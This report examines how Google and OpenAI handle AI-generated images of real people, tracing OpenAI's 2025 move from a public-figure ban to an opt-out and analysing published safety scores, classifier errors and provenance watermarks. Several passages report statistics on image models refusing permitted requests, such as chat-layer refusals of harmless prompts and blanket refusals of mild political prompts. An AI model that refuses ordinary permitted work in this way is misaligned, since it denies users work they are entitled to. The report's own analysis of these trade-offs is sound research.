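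In April, Google connected image generation to Google Photos, where many people store their family pictures. Users who switch this on don't have to upload a reference photo, because Gemini selects one from their library. They can see which photo it chose and pick another. Google says it doesn't train its models directly on the private library, though it does train on limited information such as prompts and responses. On 29 June, Google made the feature free for eligible users in the United States, which Sharon (2026) announced in *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users*.

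Google asks the owner of the photo library for permission, but not the people in the photos. Few people would object to this for a birthday card with a picture of the user's sister, but the same library may contain a former partner, colleagues at a party, or a neighbour's children. Google has gone further with likeness checks for video, at least in how it describes the product. In May it began offering subscribers an avatar that looks and sounds like them and is explicitly meant to be of the user.

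Google DeepMind says that it tests its image models before release, and for Nano Banana 2 it mentions filtered training data, red teaming, and evaluations of child safety and representation. The model card for that system, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, says that such tests helped the company improve the model. These descriptions don't show how often Gemini refuses harmful or harmless edits of real people. Google has kept releasing models since then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists version 2.1 in October 2026, and Alessio and Segaran (2026) introduced the next model that December in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, promising consistent characters and edits that last over several rounds.

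### The current rules

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, as they stood in August 2026, do not ban depicting real people or public figures. They exclude content that exploits or sexualises children, but not ordinary pictures of minors. The guidelines list kinds of harm that Gemini should avoid, whoever is in the picture, including explicit sexual material, gratuitous violence, bullying and malicious attacks, and factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances.

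These guidelines allow a fake photo of the president eating ice cream but not a sexual deepfake. It is less clear whether they allow a fake photo of the president collapsing on stage, because it isn't necessarily an attack and the guidelines don't list deceiving voters among the serious harms from inaccurate content. Google's separate rules for users cover this case by forbidding misleading claims about democratic processes. The guidelines are goals, and Google admits that Gemini will sometimes break them.

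By June 2026, Google had a form for people to report images and videos in which someone had used the Gemini app to generate or alter their likeness without their explicit consent. The person depicted signs in with a personal Google account, uploads the picture, and takes a selfie so that Google can confirm who they are. An automated system rejects the complaint if it decides that Google's AI didn't make the picture. If the system relies on the SynthID watermark, a forger who removes the watermark may also cause the complaint to be rejected.

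If Google agrees with the complaint, it may restrict or block the account of the user who made the picture. Removing the picture requires a separate request. Google doesn't tell the person who complained how the investigation is going, and its instructions don't mention any way to keep one's face out of future images. The form is open only to adults in countries where Google offers selfie verification.

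## OpenAI's change from a ban to an opt-out, March 2025

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator, built into its GPT-4o model, to ChatGPT and lifted its ban on images of public figures, in place since June 2022. ChatGPT would now draw an adult politician or film star from the name alone, unless that person asked OpenAI not to. OpenAI argued for this change at more length than its earlier ones, but it published little evidence that the ban had done more harm than good.

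### What changed

In the system card for the new generator, OpenAI said it would treat adult public figures the same way it treated people in realistic photos that users upload for editing. A user could now ask for a cartoon or a photo of the president eating ice cream. OpenAI expected the change to help with teaching, history, satire and political speech.

ChatGPT would still refuse to generate erotic images or photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, and it had extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes. The rules on hate and violence depended on context. A user could generate a swastika for a history lesson but not for extremist propaganda. Violence was generally acceptable in art and fiction, though OpenAI tried to prevent graphic, photorealistic violence in some contexts.

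Users could generate realistic pictures of invented children but could not edit an uploaded photo of a real child. To enforce this, OpenAI built a classifier that sorted uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, an adult, or a child. OpenAI set it to choose "child" in doubtful cases, so some young-looking adults could not edit photos of themselves.

OpenAI also began allowing more pictures that might be bullying, which it found hard to tell apart from self-deprecating humour. It admitted that users might harass someone in ways only the victim would recognise, and asked people to report such abuse through its help centre.

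### Jang's argument

Two days after the launch, Jang (2025), who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, explained the reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that the company was moving from blanket refusals to rules aimed at preventing real-world harm, and she expected some people to see this as lowering safety standards.

Jang's first premise is that an AI company's staff should not decide what other people may create. She wrote that after each launch, OpenAI's staff had discovered uses they had never imagined, including some that seemed obvious in hindsight. That is a good reason for them not to assume they know what a satirist or a teacher might need. But they still decided what people could create, even with fewer prohibitions. They ruled, for example, that a swastika could be acceptable and an erotic picture could not.

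The premise also leaves out the person in the picture. Jang gave the example of "make this person heavier", a request ChatGPT used to refuse. She thought the refusal implied that being heavy was offensive. The edit is harmless if the photo shows the user but may be cruel if it shows a classmate, so respect for the user's creativity isn't enough to decide whether to allow it.

Her second premise is that small, everyday benefits count. Staff often asked whether people really needed better memes when those memes could hurt someone. Jang considered this question unfair because it requires people to justify a joke between friends against a hypothetical worst case. She is right that small benefits add up when many people enjoy them, but rare harms add up too. By September 2026 people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images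 2.5* (2026). At a hypothetical rate of one in a million, more than 3,000 of those images would seriously hurt somebody each week, though OpenAI has published no such rate. The benefits and harms also go to different people, so a user's amusement doesn't compensate the person the picture humiliates.

Third, Jang argued that loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than missing out on an equal gain, leads companies to overlook what is lost by doing nothing. A harmful picture may end up in the news with the company's name attached, while nobody reports on a classroom poster that a filter prevented. This difference is real and gives companies a reason to refuse too much, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had done so. That depends on how much harm its refusals prevented and how much useful work they blocked.

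Refusals were also visible to OpenAI, which had counted a quarter of a million of them before the 2024 election but published no breakdown. Some harms are hard to see, such as a picture that circulates only among the pupils of one school.

Jang added that broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)" to the people who impose them. Midjourney's block on Biden and Trump was the easy option. Such restrictions can also be effective, as OpenAI's ban kept nearly all misleading pictures of candidates out of ChatGPT in the 2024 tests. But a ban on famous people burdens other users and doesn't cover other harmful images, such as fake pictures of ballots in a dumpster. An opt-out is also fairly easy for the company, because the people depicted have to act first.

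Finally, Jang did not want OpenAI to decide who was "important enough" for protection. Anyone the models could depict would be able to decide for themselves whether to opt out. This spares OpenAI from having to define a public figure, but if the models can draw only people with enough captioned photographs in the training data, who can be drawn from a name now depends on that data. By July, OpenAI's rules were using the term again. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) offered the opt-out to "public figures". One reader had already asked under Jang's post what she thought about opt-outs for "normal" people.

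### What OpenAI measured

The system card includes measurements of unsafe output and over-refusal. Half of its fourteen tables concern how the model portrays people, either its bias when the prompt leaves their appearance open or its accuracy when the subject implies it. One table covers the mistake that had embarrassed Google a year earlier. In OpenAI's tests, pictures of subjects such as the Founding Fathers matched what a user would expect 97% of the time, up from 92% with DALL·E 3.

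The part of the card on public figures contains no numbers. OpenAI did not estimate how much harm pictures of public figures had done or were likely to do, or how many legitimate requests the ban had blocked. It also didn't report how well the new safeguards worked for public figures. Its tests measured whether the system followed the new policy and did not assess whether the policy was a good one.

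Neither the card nor Jang's post mentions the reviews of deepfakes in the 2024 elections, although those reviews give some support to her complaint about worst cases.

The case that OpenAI's safeguards had improved is stronger. Jang cited "more precise technical levers" as one reason for the more permissive rules. OpenAI's check on finished images now included a model trained to reason about its content policies using both text and images. A ban on names can be enforced with a list, but a rule that allows an image of a politician at a podium and forbids a sexual image of the same politician needs a check of this kind. Such a check makes a narrower rule feasible, but it doesn't show how much harm the rule will let through.

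OpenAI promised to monitor how people used the feature and adjust the policy if necessary. Jang wrote that later changes would be part of the process, not a sign of failure. This is a reasonable way to handle a decision made with little evidence, provided the company measures the results. Unless it publishes those measurements, outsiders can't tell whether the policy remains in place because it works well or because nobody has revisited it.

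### A looser rule for a more realistic model

OpenAI relaxed the rule just as it became easier to make a convincing fake. On its page introducing the system card, OpenAI called the new generator significantly more capable than the DALL·E 3 models and advertised its photorealistic output. OpenAI warned in the card that the new abilities could create risks "in ways that previous models could not". It had tried to stop DALL·E 3 from depicting public figures even in paintings, but it now let the new generator make realistic photos of them.

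If the ban was meant to prevent deception, this order is backwards. If OpenAI cared mainly about satire and teaching, it could have allowed only pictures of public figures that nobody would mistake for photographs. The classifier it had built to protect children suggests this was technically possible. In OpenAI's test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 99% of the photorealistic people, though about one in ten of the images it flagged didn't contain one. OpenAI used it on uploads and would have had to adapt it to check generated images.

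Such a rule would have had drawbacks, since a history teacher may want a realistic scene and a very lifelike painting is hard to classify. But political cartoonists have long worked without photorealism. OpenAI did not say whether it had considered this compromise. It adopted a similar one in October 2026, when ChatGPT began to draw scenes of election interference only as cartoons.

### Competitors, complaints and politics

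The new rule followed a wider change in how OpenAI wanted its models to behave. On 12 February 2025 it revised its Model Spec, the document that defines this behaviour. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised users the freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm. The image generator's system card cites the Model Spec on creative freedom, so the Spec's influence is well documented. However, OpenAI's main argument in the announcement was that no idea should be off limits for discussion. That argument does not cover images of real people, since users can discuss a politician without a fabricated photo.

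OpenAI had also been consulting the public through pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. It said the early results had led to some changes in the Model Spec, but acknowledged that the studies didn't yet reflect broad opinion. It didn't say whether anyone had asked the participants about pictures of real people.

There were also complaints about refusals. Windows Central's *I love ChatGPT-4o's unhinged image-generation capabilities* described most AI tools as heavily censored and raised the concern that OpenAI would soon tighten its rules again. Cheng and colleagues' tests of DALL·E 3 support the complaint. Jang herself discussed over-refusal, but her examples of rejected requests involved body shape and facial features, not politicians.

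It is less certain that competition mattered. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been making realistic pictures of American politicians with few limits since 2024, as a CNN test in CTV News' *Elon Musk's AI photo tool is generating realistic, fake images* showed. The Decoder suspected that Jang's account of a natural evolution in OpenAI's thinking was incomplete and pointed to Grok as one likely influence. Jang didn't mention competitors. But Google, another rival, kept refusing to make realistic pictures of identifiable people for another six months. A million people reportedly signed up to ChatGPT in one hour after the launch, but this doesn't show that competition drove the decision, which came earlier. Many of them also seem to have come for cartoons in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli.

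Commentators emphasized the political climate most. Kowatek's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT*, a repost of a February TechCrunch article, reports that David Sacks, Marc Andreessen and Musk, all close to President Trump, had accused OpenAI of deliberate censorship. OpenAI had also begun Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, which made its relations with the government more important. In March, Republican congressman Jim Jordan asked OpenAI, Google and other companies about possible collusion with the Biden administration to censor AI content, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT’s safeguards around image creation*.

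There is little evidence that this pressure changed the image policy. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, is the best-informed person to have suggested a political motive. Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* quotes him as saying he "would not be shocked" to find some "trying to impress the new administration". He was guessing about the timing and presentation of the Model Spec, which he had not yet read in full, and he didn't mention images. OpenAI denied a political motive. It told TechCrunch that its changes reflected a long-held belief in giving users more control, and that its technology was only now good enough for sensitive subjects.

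Jordan's letters can't have started the shift, because the Model Spec came out a month earlier. It is also unclear how much a president would welcome a tool that lets anyone make a realistic picture of him. The political explanation fits the general loosening better than this particular rule. Some people outside politics had also wanted the loosening. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman thought that weighing costs and benefits before answering each question could give the company too much moral authority. Willison (2025) recalled that OpenAI had once seemed to push San Francisco's values on the whole world.

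### How the opt-out works

The opt-out was hard to find at first. The system card said that public figures could opt out but didn't explain how. Three days after the launch, BGR's *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes are going viral* (2025) asked where the opt-out list was and why OpenAI hadn't announced it before releasing the generator. By 22 July, OpenAI's policy page linked to an opt-out form. The page doesn't explain how OpenAI checks the identity of the person submitting the form, how long the process takes, or whether the block also covers cartoons and uploaded photos.

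OpenAI hasn't said who has opted out, or how many people have. In April 2025 the media researcher Kieran Lindsay, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), observed that "our politicians" had apparently decided against opting out or didn't know they could. In a test that autumn, published by CJR, journalists got ChatGPT to draw JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York at a protest. This suggests that none of them had an effective block at the time.

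ChatGPT refused to draw about half of the people in that test, but not necessarily because they had opted out. Other possible causes include a filter that misclassified the prompt or a chat model that still followed the old rule. In the week after the launch, ChatGPT responded to a GZERO Media reporter that it couldn't create images of real people at all, then drew an easily recognisable Trump when asked for someone resembling him. GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* presents this as a failure of the safeguards, though under the new policy the mistake was arguably the initial refusal.

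The trick would matter more for someone who had opted out. A name filter misses descriptions and uploaded photos, so OpenAI can fully enforce an opt-out only by checking faces, which requires reference photos of everyone on the list. Software measures the face in each reference photo and compares the measurements with those of every face in a new image. It blocks the image if any face is a close enough match.

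OpenAI has to decide how closely a face must match one on the opt-out list before the software blocks the image. A stricter threshold blocks fewer strangers who resemble people on the list, but it also misses more of the people on it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people have opted out, that a billion of each week's images contain one face, and that the software makes one false match in every million comparisons. It would then make a trillion comparisons and wrongly block about a million images a week. OpenAI could reduce the errors by comparing faces only when the prompt hints at somebody famous, but the software would then miss some people on the list who appear in uploaded images or are described vaguely.

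Face matching also raises a privacy problem, because people who want to keep their faces out of OpenAI's pictures may have to let the company store and recognise those faces. OpenAI can at least ask for permission when someone opts out. Under its old ban, it checked DALL·E 3's pictures for famous people's faces, whether or not they had asked for protection. OpenAI hasn't published how it recognises people who opt out, so it may rely on names alone.

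### Burden and consent

Chris Smith objected in the BGR article that celebrities have to act to prevent something they never agreed to. ChatGPT was producing pictures of celebrities before most of them could have heard of the list. Anyone who wants to stay out of AI pictures altogether also has to find and fill in a similar form at every other company that offers one.

OpenAI can reply that well-known people have agents and press offices, and that filling in a form is a small burden compared with a ban that affected every user. This argument is reasonable for a film star or a president, but weaker for a local councillor or minor celebrity who has no staff and whom the model may still be able to draw. Jang wanted the policy to treat everyone equally regardless of status, but the right to opt out is more useful to people who can pay someone to exercise it for them.

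The objection about consent is harder to answer, because OpenAI requires permission in similar cases. Its policy page of July 2025 forbids users to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. After launching its Sora video generator, OpenAI told US senators in a letter that its policies prohibited using someone's likeness without permission. Its *Service terms* require express consent before anyone uses the Prompt-to-Voice tool to reproduce a person's voice. The GPT-4o generator also refused to imitate the style of living artists without their having to ask, although a famous artist had to opt out to prevent it from depicting their face.

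The usual reply is that public figures have never had a right to approve every picture of themselves. Cartoonists don't ask ministers for permission, and if they had to, few unflattering cartoons of ministers would appear. This is a good argument against requiring consent for satire, but it also counts against the opt-out. OpenAI named satire and political speech among the benefits of its change, yet if the opt-out covers every picture of a person, politicians can use it to block satirical and political images of themselves. OpenAI could avoid this by limiting the opt-out for politicians to realistic pictures.

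Smith did not think satire justified the new rule. He argued that people who could draw political cartoons had never needed ChatGPT, and that viewers recognise a cartoon as satire. He worried about pictures that viewers can't distinguish from photos, and noted that ChatGPT's images had no visible watermark. OpenAI did attach C2PA metadata to them and had an internal tool to help identify its own images, but neither helps much when a voter sees a screenshot on a phone. Smith's argument about cartoonists also leaves out people who can't draw, who gained the most from the change, both for making jokes and for making forgeries.

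Critics could also point out that OpenAI was promoting an opt-out for faces although it had opposed one that would have required it to give up training data. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reports that the company cited "significant implementation challenges" in opposing proposals to let copyright owners opt out of AI training. The two cases differ, because blocking a face in new pictures is easier than removing somebody's work from a model already trained on it.

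The opt-out makes little difference for people who aren't famous. On 28 March the White House posted a Ghibli-style cartoon of a real woman crying after immigration officers detained her. Whichever tool its staff used, making such a picture requires only a photo of the person. The woman had no reason to look for an opt-out form beforehand, and OpenAI doesn't say that its form covers uploaded photos. Her protection under OpenAI's rules would have been the requirement for explicit consent, which the software can't check.

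### The policy in late 2026

OpenAI had not restored the ban by late 2026. Its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A copy of the policies from October 2025 already contained this clause, and the 2026 list of changes doesn't mention likenesses. The clause still allows an obvious cartoon of the president, but a realistic picture of the president eating ice cream is more doubtful, because viewers could mistake it for a real photo. Read strictly, the rules may therefore forbid some of the pictures that OpenAI deliberately stopped blocking in March 2025.

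The models had meanwhile become even more realistic. In its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and Images 2.5 in September, OpenAI warned that each could make more convincing deepfakes if it had no safeguards. It said that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people broke its rules and that it tried to block them. In its tests for Images 2.5, one category of unwanted material included both "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" and religious satire.

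It is less clear what became of the opt-out. OpenAI had meanwhile moved towards asking people for permission first in its Sora video app, but it closed the app in April 2026, according to a notice on its page *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). In October 2025, it had also said in a joint statement with the estate of Martin Luther King Jr., quoted by Fortune (2025), that public figures and their families should ultimately control their likenesses. Yet the two system cards from 2026 and the current usage policies don't mention an opt-out for images, though OpenAI hasn't announced its end.

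## Tests of the safeguards that replaced OpenAI's ban, 2025 to 2026

When OpenAI lifted its ban on images of public figures in March 2025, it began relying on narrower checks to tell acceptable pictures of real people from harmful ones. In OpenAI's own tests, these checks stopped most forbidden images, but the first version also refused many permitted requests. OpenAI gives no separate score for pictures of real people in its system cards for GPT-4o images, ChatGPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5, and in the two cards from 2026 it doesn't report how often permitted requests were refused. Outside researchers have measured only some of what the cards omit.

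### The price of an extra check

The GPT-4o system can stop a request at three points. The chat model may refuse it, classifiers may block the text or an uploaded picture, and a reasoning model and more classifiers check the finished image. OpenAI adds restrictions for users it believes are under 18.

OpenAI asked outside red teamers to get forbidden images out of this system in any way they could, then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test with two scores. The first, not_unsafe, is the share of cases without unsafe output, and the second, not_overrefuse, is the share without over-refusal. Each score means little without the other, because a system could get a perfect 1 on the first by refusing everything, or on the second by refusing nothing.

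OpenAI ran the test with and without the chat model's refusals. Adding them cut unsafe output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. If both rates are shares of the same conversations, as OpenAI's breakdown by subject suggests, the chat model's refusals prevented 16 unsafe images per 1,000 conversations and added 85 wrongful refusals, or about five for every unsafe image prevented.

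Five lost memes are a small price for preventing one sexual deepfake, but a high one for preventing a film poster with slightly too much blood. OpenAI's scores treat all violations alike, so they can't show which of these bargains it was making. The table gives the error rates (1 minus the score) for its main tests:

| Test prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with chat refusals |
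|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers, all subjects | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Outside red teamers, violence, abuse and hate | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Outside red teamers, erotic content | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The row on violence, abuse and hate is probably the most relevant to people depicted against their will, because it covers bullying. The chat model's refusals helped most there, but the system then refused a fifth of the permitted requests. This supports OpenAI's remark that bullying is hard to tell from self-deprecating humour.

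On prompts that reflected real-world use, the complete system scored 0.932 for not_unsafe and 0.993 for not_overrefuse. Per 1,000 prompts, the chat model's refusals prevented three unsafe images and wrongly blocked three acceptable requests, a much better ratio than in the red teamers' test. Red teamers deliberately work near the limits of the policy, where a cautious chat model makes most of its mistakes, and ordinary requests rarely come close to those limits.

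Oddly, though, ordinary prompts led to unsafe output more than twice as often as the red teamers' prompts did, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. It says that it drew the ordinary prompts from different safety categories to represent what the system encounters in use. They more likely represented requests that touch on sensitive subjects than all requests, since otherwise about one in 15 of ChatGPT's pictures would have broken its rules, which seems implausible. Perhaps the filters also catch a blatant attack more easily than a borderline request from someone with no bad intentions.

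Some of the scores are less exact than their three decimal places imply. OpenAI reports a not_unsafe score of 0.999 for 25 conversations about illicit activities, although one failure would lower the score to 0.96. OpenAI may have averaged several runs of each conversation.

Cheng and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 both inside ChatGPT and in its developer version. The developer version refused an average of 18.5% of their harmless prompts, about a third of the rate inside ChatGPT. This difference also suggests that a stricter layer in ChatGPT adds over-refusal.

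### Adults whom the classifier takes for children

OpenAI used a classifier to keep users from editing photos of real children. It tested the classifier on 919 photorealistic pictures of adults, 1,113 photorealistic pictures of children, and nearly 2,000 pictures that weren't photorealistic. The classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic pictures of children and 77.6% of those of adults (recall). For both groups, 80% of its labels were correct (precision).

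In approximate counts, the classifier correctly labelled 1,080 of the 1,113 children and 713 of the 919 adults. It put only about 20 photorealistic people of any age in the third group, "no photorealistic person", so it must have labelled at least 185 of the remaining 206 adults as children, or about one in five of all the adults.

OpenAI chose this error because the opposite one is more dangerous. Mistaking an adult for a child inconveniences the adult, who can't edit a portrait, but mistaking a child for an adult removes the protection of the editing ban and leaves only the other filters to prevent an abusive edit. OpenAI could have recognised more adults by requiring more certainty before it applied the label "child", but it would then have missed more than 33 children.

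In everyday use, an even larger share of the "child" labels may be wrong, because the test contained more children than adults. If users uploaded 9,000 photos of adults and 1,000 of children, the classifier would, at the tested rates, correctly label 970 children and wrongly label at least 1,800 adults as children, so about two thirds of its "child" labels would be wrong. The real share could be lower if OpenAI chose unusually young-looking adults for its test.

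The classifier also returns "child" when a photo shows both an adult and a child. Parents therefore couldn't change the background of a picture of themselves with their children, although family photos were one of the uses OpenAI cited in 2022 when it let people upload faces again.

### Accurate founders and varied doctors

On subjects that allow no demographic variety, such as the Founding Fathers, GPT-4o scored 97% for accuracy and DALL·E 3 scored 92%. OpenAI wants the model to comply when a user explicitly asks for a historically wrong race or gender, and the test excludes such requests.

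The pictures also became more varied when the prompt left a person's appearance open. OpenAI generated 20 pictures for each prompt that asked for one person, such as "a doctor". GPT-4o showed people of more than one race for 85% of these prompts, up from 52% with DALL·E 3, and the share of white people fell from 90% to 67%. A company can evidently improve variety and historical accuracy together, at least when it starts with little variety. OpenAI doesn't say how many historical prompts it used. Its test also included "a stereotypical Indian person", so a model can earn part of its score by reproducing a stereotype.

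### ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5

OpenAI changed its testing method for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), the company wrote prompts designed to produce every kind of forbidden image it tracks and had the model generate 3,112 images. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and by consensus 685 images broke the rules. The prompt and image checks would have caught 658 of these and missed 27, or 0.9% of all the images.

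Used alone, the image check missed 87 of the 685 violations and the prompt check missed 156. Both missed the same 27 images, compared with about 20 expected if their errors were independent, so the checks have mostly different weaknesses.

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons about a request and can search the web before generating an image. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a forbidden request into a harmless one, and only 6.7% of its images broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. The filters caught a smaller share of violations in thinking mode (87.5%) than in standard mode (96.1%), but the share of unsafe images that remained was about the same, at 0.8%. This kind of safeguard can frustrate users in ways that a count of refusals would miss, for example when someone asks for a biting caricature and gets a bland one.

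In September, OpenAI compared Images 2.0 with the two models in Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare. It again used prompts designed to cause violations and reported how often an unsafe image would have reached the user:

| Prompts | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
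| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

Sunburst seems to have cut unsafe political images by two thirds, but from a very small number. OpenAI's card gives percentages rather than counts, and these fit a set of 282 political prompts, with three unsafe images from Images 2.0 and one from Sunburst. The "other" category appears to contain about 915 prompts, with 19 unsafe images from Images 2.0 and 15 from Sunburst.

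None of the differences in unsafe images was statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only those on which exactly one failed. The difference of two images on the political prompts could easily be chance. Overall, the percentages fit 51 unsafe images from Images 2.0 and 34 from Sunburst, out of 3,112 prompts. This difference of 17 would have been highly significant if Sunburst had failed only on prompts on which Images 2.0 also failed, so the two models must have failed mostly on different prompts. Sunburst may be safer, but it also produced unsafe images for prompts that Images 2.0 had handled correctly.

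OpenAI found one significant change overall. Sunburst answered 77.0% of the prompts with a safe image, up from 75.2%, and its safeguards blocked 21.9%, down from 23.1%. People who asked for something forbidden were therefore slightly more likely than before to receive an acceptable picture instead of an error message.

It is still impossible to tell how well these safeguards protect real people. The "other" category mixes fabricated or compromising pictures of real people with religious satire and attempts to bypass the rules. A fake nude of an actress might instead count as sexual, and a fake photo of a senator taking a bribe might count as political. OpenAI could show how well the safeguards work by reporting results for all prompts about identifiable people, whatever else was in the picture.

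### Why the scores don't form a series

The unsafe rates of 2.9% for GPT-4o and 1.09% for Images 2.5 are not directly comparable, because OpenAI changed both the prompts and the way it judged the images. In 2025 it reused red teamers' conversations, including ones that asked for permitted images, while in 2026 it used prompts meant to produce violations. It had also moved from matching images against a list of forbidden categories to judging the risk of real harm, and it kept revising its safety policies.

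In April OpenAI reported that 0.9% of the test images from Images 2.0 were unsafe and undetected. In September it reported 1.64% for the same model. The number of prompts seems to have been the same, and an increase from 27 images to about 51 is probably too large for chance alone. OpenAI may have changed the grader, the prompts or the configuration of the safeguards, but it doesn't say. Since one model's score can almost double between two cards, a difference between models in different cards is weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

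OpenAI warns that the 1.09% rate applies to prompts written to cause trouble and doesn't reflect ordinary use. Multiplying it by the billions of images that ChatGPT users generate each week therefore wouldn't give a valid estimate of how many harmful images they make.

The more serious omission from the 2026 cards is the rate at which harmless requests were refused. OpenAI had justified ending the ban largely by what users lose through such refusals, and it measured them in 2025. A filter that blocked every picture of a politician would do very well on the new tests, as the old ban did in the tests of 2024. The small fall in blocked prompts suggests that OpenAI didn't improve its score by blocking more. But those prompts were all meant to cause violations, so the fall is little evidence of how the safeguards treat harmless requests, such as a teacher's request for a picture of a parliamentary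 debate.

### Refusals that outsiders measured

In March 2026, Sony researchers sent fourteen image generators 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*). For each subject, three prompts gave the name and six only described its appearance. Celebrities were the subject of 414 prompts. A separate AI model then checked every image for a recognisable person, character or logo.

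GPT Image 1, the developer version of the GPT-4o generator, refused 16% of all prompts, and DALL·E 3 refused 11%. GPT Image 1 refused more often despite its looser policy on public figures, partly because of prompts about superheroes and villains. It refused 37% to 40% of prompts that described one of these characters without a name, either at some length or in keywords. When prompts described celebrities without naming them, GPT Image 1 refused 2% to 7% and DALL·E 3 refused 7% to 9%.

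OpenAI's newer system thus seemed to protect a comic-book character more strictly than an actor's face. The descriptions may partly explain this. A cape and a golden lasso identify Wonder Woman, while dark hair and a strong jaw could describe thousands of men, so the filters had less to recognise in the celebrity prompts. The error codes also didn't show which rule had caused a refusal.

The pictures changed more. The detector found something recognisable in 10% to 16% of GPT Image 1's results for unnamed celebrities, compared with 2% of DALL·E 3's. DALL·E 3 therefore avoided famous faces without refusing many prompts. This fits Greene and colleagues' finding that it usually rewrote requests for politicians as requests for strangers. These rates are rough because the detector was right only 68% of the time on labelled images, and more realistic portraits may also have caused more false alarms.

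In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of fewer refusals on political subjects. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects, including politics, policing and immigration, and adapted them to 31 combinations of language and place. They tested DALL·E 3 in January 2025, while the ban was in force, and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026.

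DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China, 66% of the Chinese-language prompts about Taiwan and 50% of the Russian-language prompts about Russia, but under 17% of those about English-speaking countries. GPT-Image-1.5 refused no more than 20% of prompts in any subject area, with no major differences between places. The researchers had given DALL·E 3 more attempts at each prompt, so its higher refusal rates weren't due to fewer retries.

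The study's prompts named roles, such as "an opposition politician in Australia", rather than individuals. DALL·E 3 responded to that prompt with a generic politician in front of the Sydney Opera House. Many of DALL·E 3's refusals of such mild requests were therefore probably mistakes, and the study provides some evidence of blocked legitimate uses, which OpenAI never published. But a general filter on political content, rather than the ban on public figures, may have caused these refusals. The problem was also concentrated in politics. Across all subjects, 152 of the 8,960 prompts never produced an image with DALL·E 3, and 105 never did with GPT-Image-1.5.

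*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated images, found an even lower refusal rate for a later model, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which returned no image for 18 requests, or 0.3%. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2% of requests and 44.0% of those about race. One neutral prompt it refused every time was "Bangladesh's social environment toward women." However, the prompts weren't about named people, and a low refusal rate doesn't show that a system stops harmful pictures.

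Researchers have not yet asked OpenAI's 2026 models for images of named politicians and celebrities in matched harmless and harmful scenes, such as a president eating ice cream and the same president collapsing on stage. Such a test would measure both wrongful refusals and harmful images for the same set of people. Journalists came fairly close in 2025, when they found that ChatGPT drew about half of 15 well-known people at a protest, but they used only one harmless scene. Chomnalez and Rubinson tested only false claims, and only on Google's model.

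### Marks on images that people share

Once a user downloads a picture, OpenAI can no longer block it and relies on provenance marks to show where it came from. Since 2024, it has attached C2PA metadata to its images. The metadata can record which tool made a file and when, and a cryptographic signature lets software confirm that the record came from OpenAI. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance from authenticity. A valid record describes a file's history, but it can't establish that the picture truthfully represents an event. For example, a genuine photograph with valid metadata can still carry a false caption.

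Metadata can also be lost accidentally when a website processes an upload or someone takes a screenshot, and people who want to deceive can remove it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter them, a platform would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious. This would be fair only if cameras and editing programs also attached records to genuine pictures and websites preserved them, because until then most pictures without metadata will be innocent.

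A watermark in the pixels is harder to lose. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that it was adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT and its developer tools. On a help page, OpenAI says only that the watermark "may persist through some edits or transformations".

In *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers tested the method on 30 common changes to an image, including changes to colour and quality. They set the detector to give false alarms on an average of 0.1% of unmarked images under the most difficult changes. At that rate, a platform that checked 100 million genuine photos a day would mislabel 100,000 of them. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the marked images.

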